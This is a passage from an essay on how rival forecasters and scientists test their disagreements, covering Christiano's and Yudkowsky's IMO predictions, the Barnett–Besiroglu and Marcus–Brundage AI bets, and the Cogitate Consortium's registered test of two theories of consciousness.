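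In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, and had set a rule in advance for identifying it. In 2024, a DeepMind system had solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because of the mix of topics, and the system had not solved it. In 2025, the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which neither system solved.

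Christiano had said that gold in only some years, without the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction but by less. By his own terms, the result justified less than the full rise to 40%. It is unclear whether he made that update. In October 2023, he had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 40% chance of AI being able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) by 2040. That is a different milestone, but it suggests that other evidence had moved him well before the medal.

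### Two wagers for money

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet in April 2022, in reply to a post claiming a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They thought this much too high. They listed seven events, including high scores on three benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an enormous training run and a robot that could unload a dishwasher. They bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, they wanted odds of three to one in their favour.

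Two people accepted bets. One bet $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and the other bet $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Barnett conceded in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, because he thought he would very probably lose. Besiroglu conceded that December.

Besiroglu's early concession was admirable, but it settled less than it seemed to. Someone with long timelines could easily have expected two of the seven events by 2026, since high benchmark scores don't require transformative AI to be close. According to FutureSearch's records, Besiroglu did not shorten his own timeline between 2023 and early 2025, the period in which he conceded. This was consistent, because the bet's terms did not specify what losing would imply about his timeline.

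The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is still open. They announced it at the end of 2024, with ten tasks for AI to master by the end of 2027. If judges decide that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At these stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of losing is anything below 91%. The bet is therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but almost no evidence of Marcus's, since even someone who thought AI would probably master eight of the tasks could sensibly have taken Marcus's side.

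Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human help. For Brundage to win, AI can miss only two of the ten, so it has to manage at least one of these three. Brundage could cite the proofs of 2026 as the discovery, if the judges count mathematics. The proofs also help his case on another task, turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. He will need other evidence that AI can understand films and novels and write large programs without bugs.

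The bet does not cover either man's timeline, so if Marcus loses, he can say that the tasks did not amount to AGI, and if Brundage loses, he can say that AI was a year late.

### A registered test of two theories of consciousness

Scientists have gone further than AI forecasters in specifying their tests in advance. The Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness against predictions that supporters of each had agreed to before the data came in, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex.

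The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Some of each theory's predictions held, but important ones failed. The first theory had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while a person sees an image, but the team did not find it. The second had predicted a burst of activity when the image disappears, as the workspace updates, but the burst was mostly absent.

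Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters gave reasons why the failed predictions did not refute their theories, such as too few electrodes in the relevant brain areas. After the team presented its first results in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Among other complaints, they said the experiments had tested predictions with no real logical connection to the theory's core.

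A related collaboration has run into the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that an experiment may test one theory directly, while rival theories need extra assumptions to predict anything. Proponents of those rival theories then have little confidence in their predictions. Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also push researchers towards peripheral predictions.

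Registration kept anyone from changing a prediction afterwards, but a pass-or-fail prediction doesn't show how much a failure should lower confidence in the theory. Suppose a supporter is 70% confident in a theory. She says a burst of activity has a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. A missing burst is then one seventh as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong, so her confidence falls to 25% when no burst appears. If she had said 60% and 50%, it would fall only to 65%. If supporters had registered figures like these, they could still have questioned the electrodes, but others would have known how strong the evidence was that those doubts had to explain away.

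### Committing to what a result means

All these rivals stated some expectations clearly, but only some also stated what the outcome would imply for the larger dispute. Christiano did so for his timeline, and the 22 forecasters did so for catastrophe, so others can calculate how far each of them should update and can see that Vincent and Stella would update in opposite directions. In the two wagers and the consciousness experiment, the rivals specified the events but not what they would imply, so the losers had more room to keep their views.

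Clear stakes don't guarantee a useful test either. The 22 forecasters wrote down everything required by the method and found that no single question resolving by 2030 would close much of the gap between them. The workshop failed at an earlier step, because its participants could not find strong predictions on which they disagreed.

Few people give up a theory, even when the method works. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own account held and when their rival's did. A timeline dispute could produce the same kind of gain, for instance if Vincent and Stella agreed that growth is reassuring only when people control the AI behind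 it.

Marcus and Brundage could still improve their bet. Before the end of 2027, each could publish his current probability of AGI by an agreed date, and what that probability would be if AI masters at least eight of the ten tasks and if it masters fewer.
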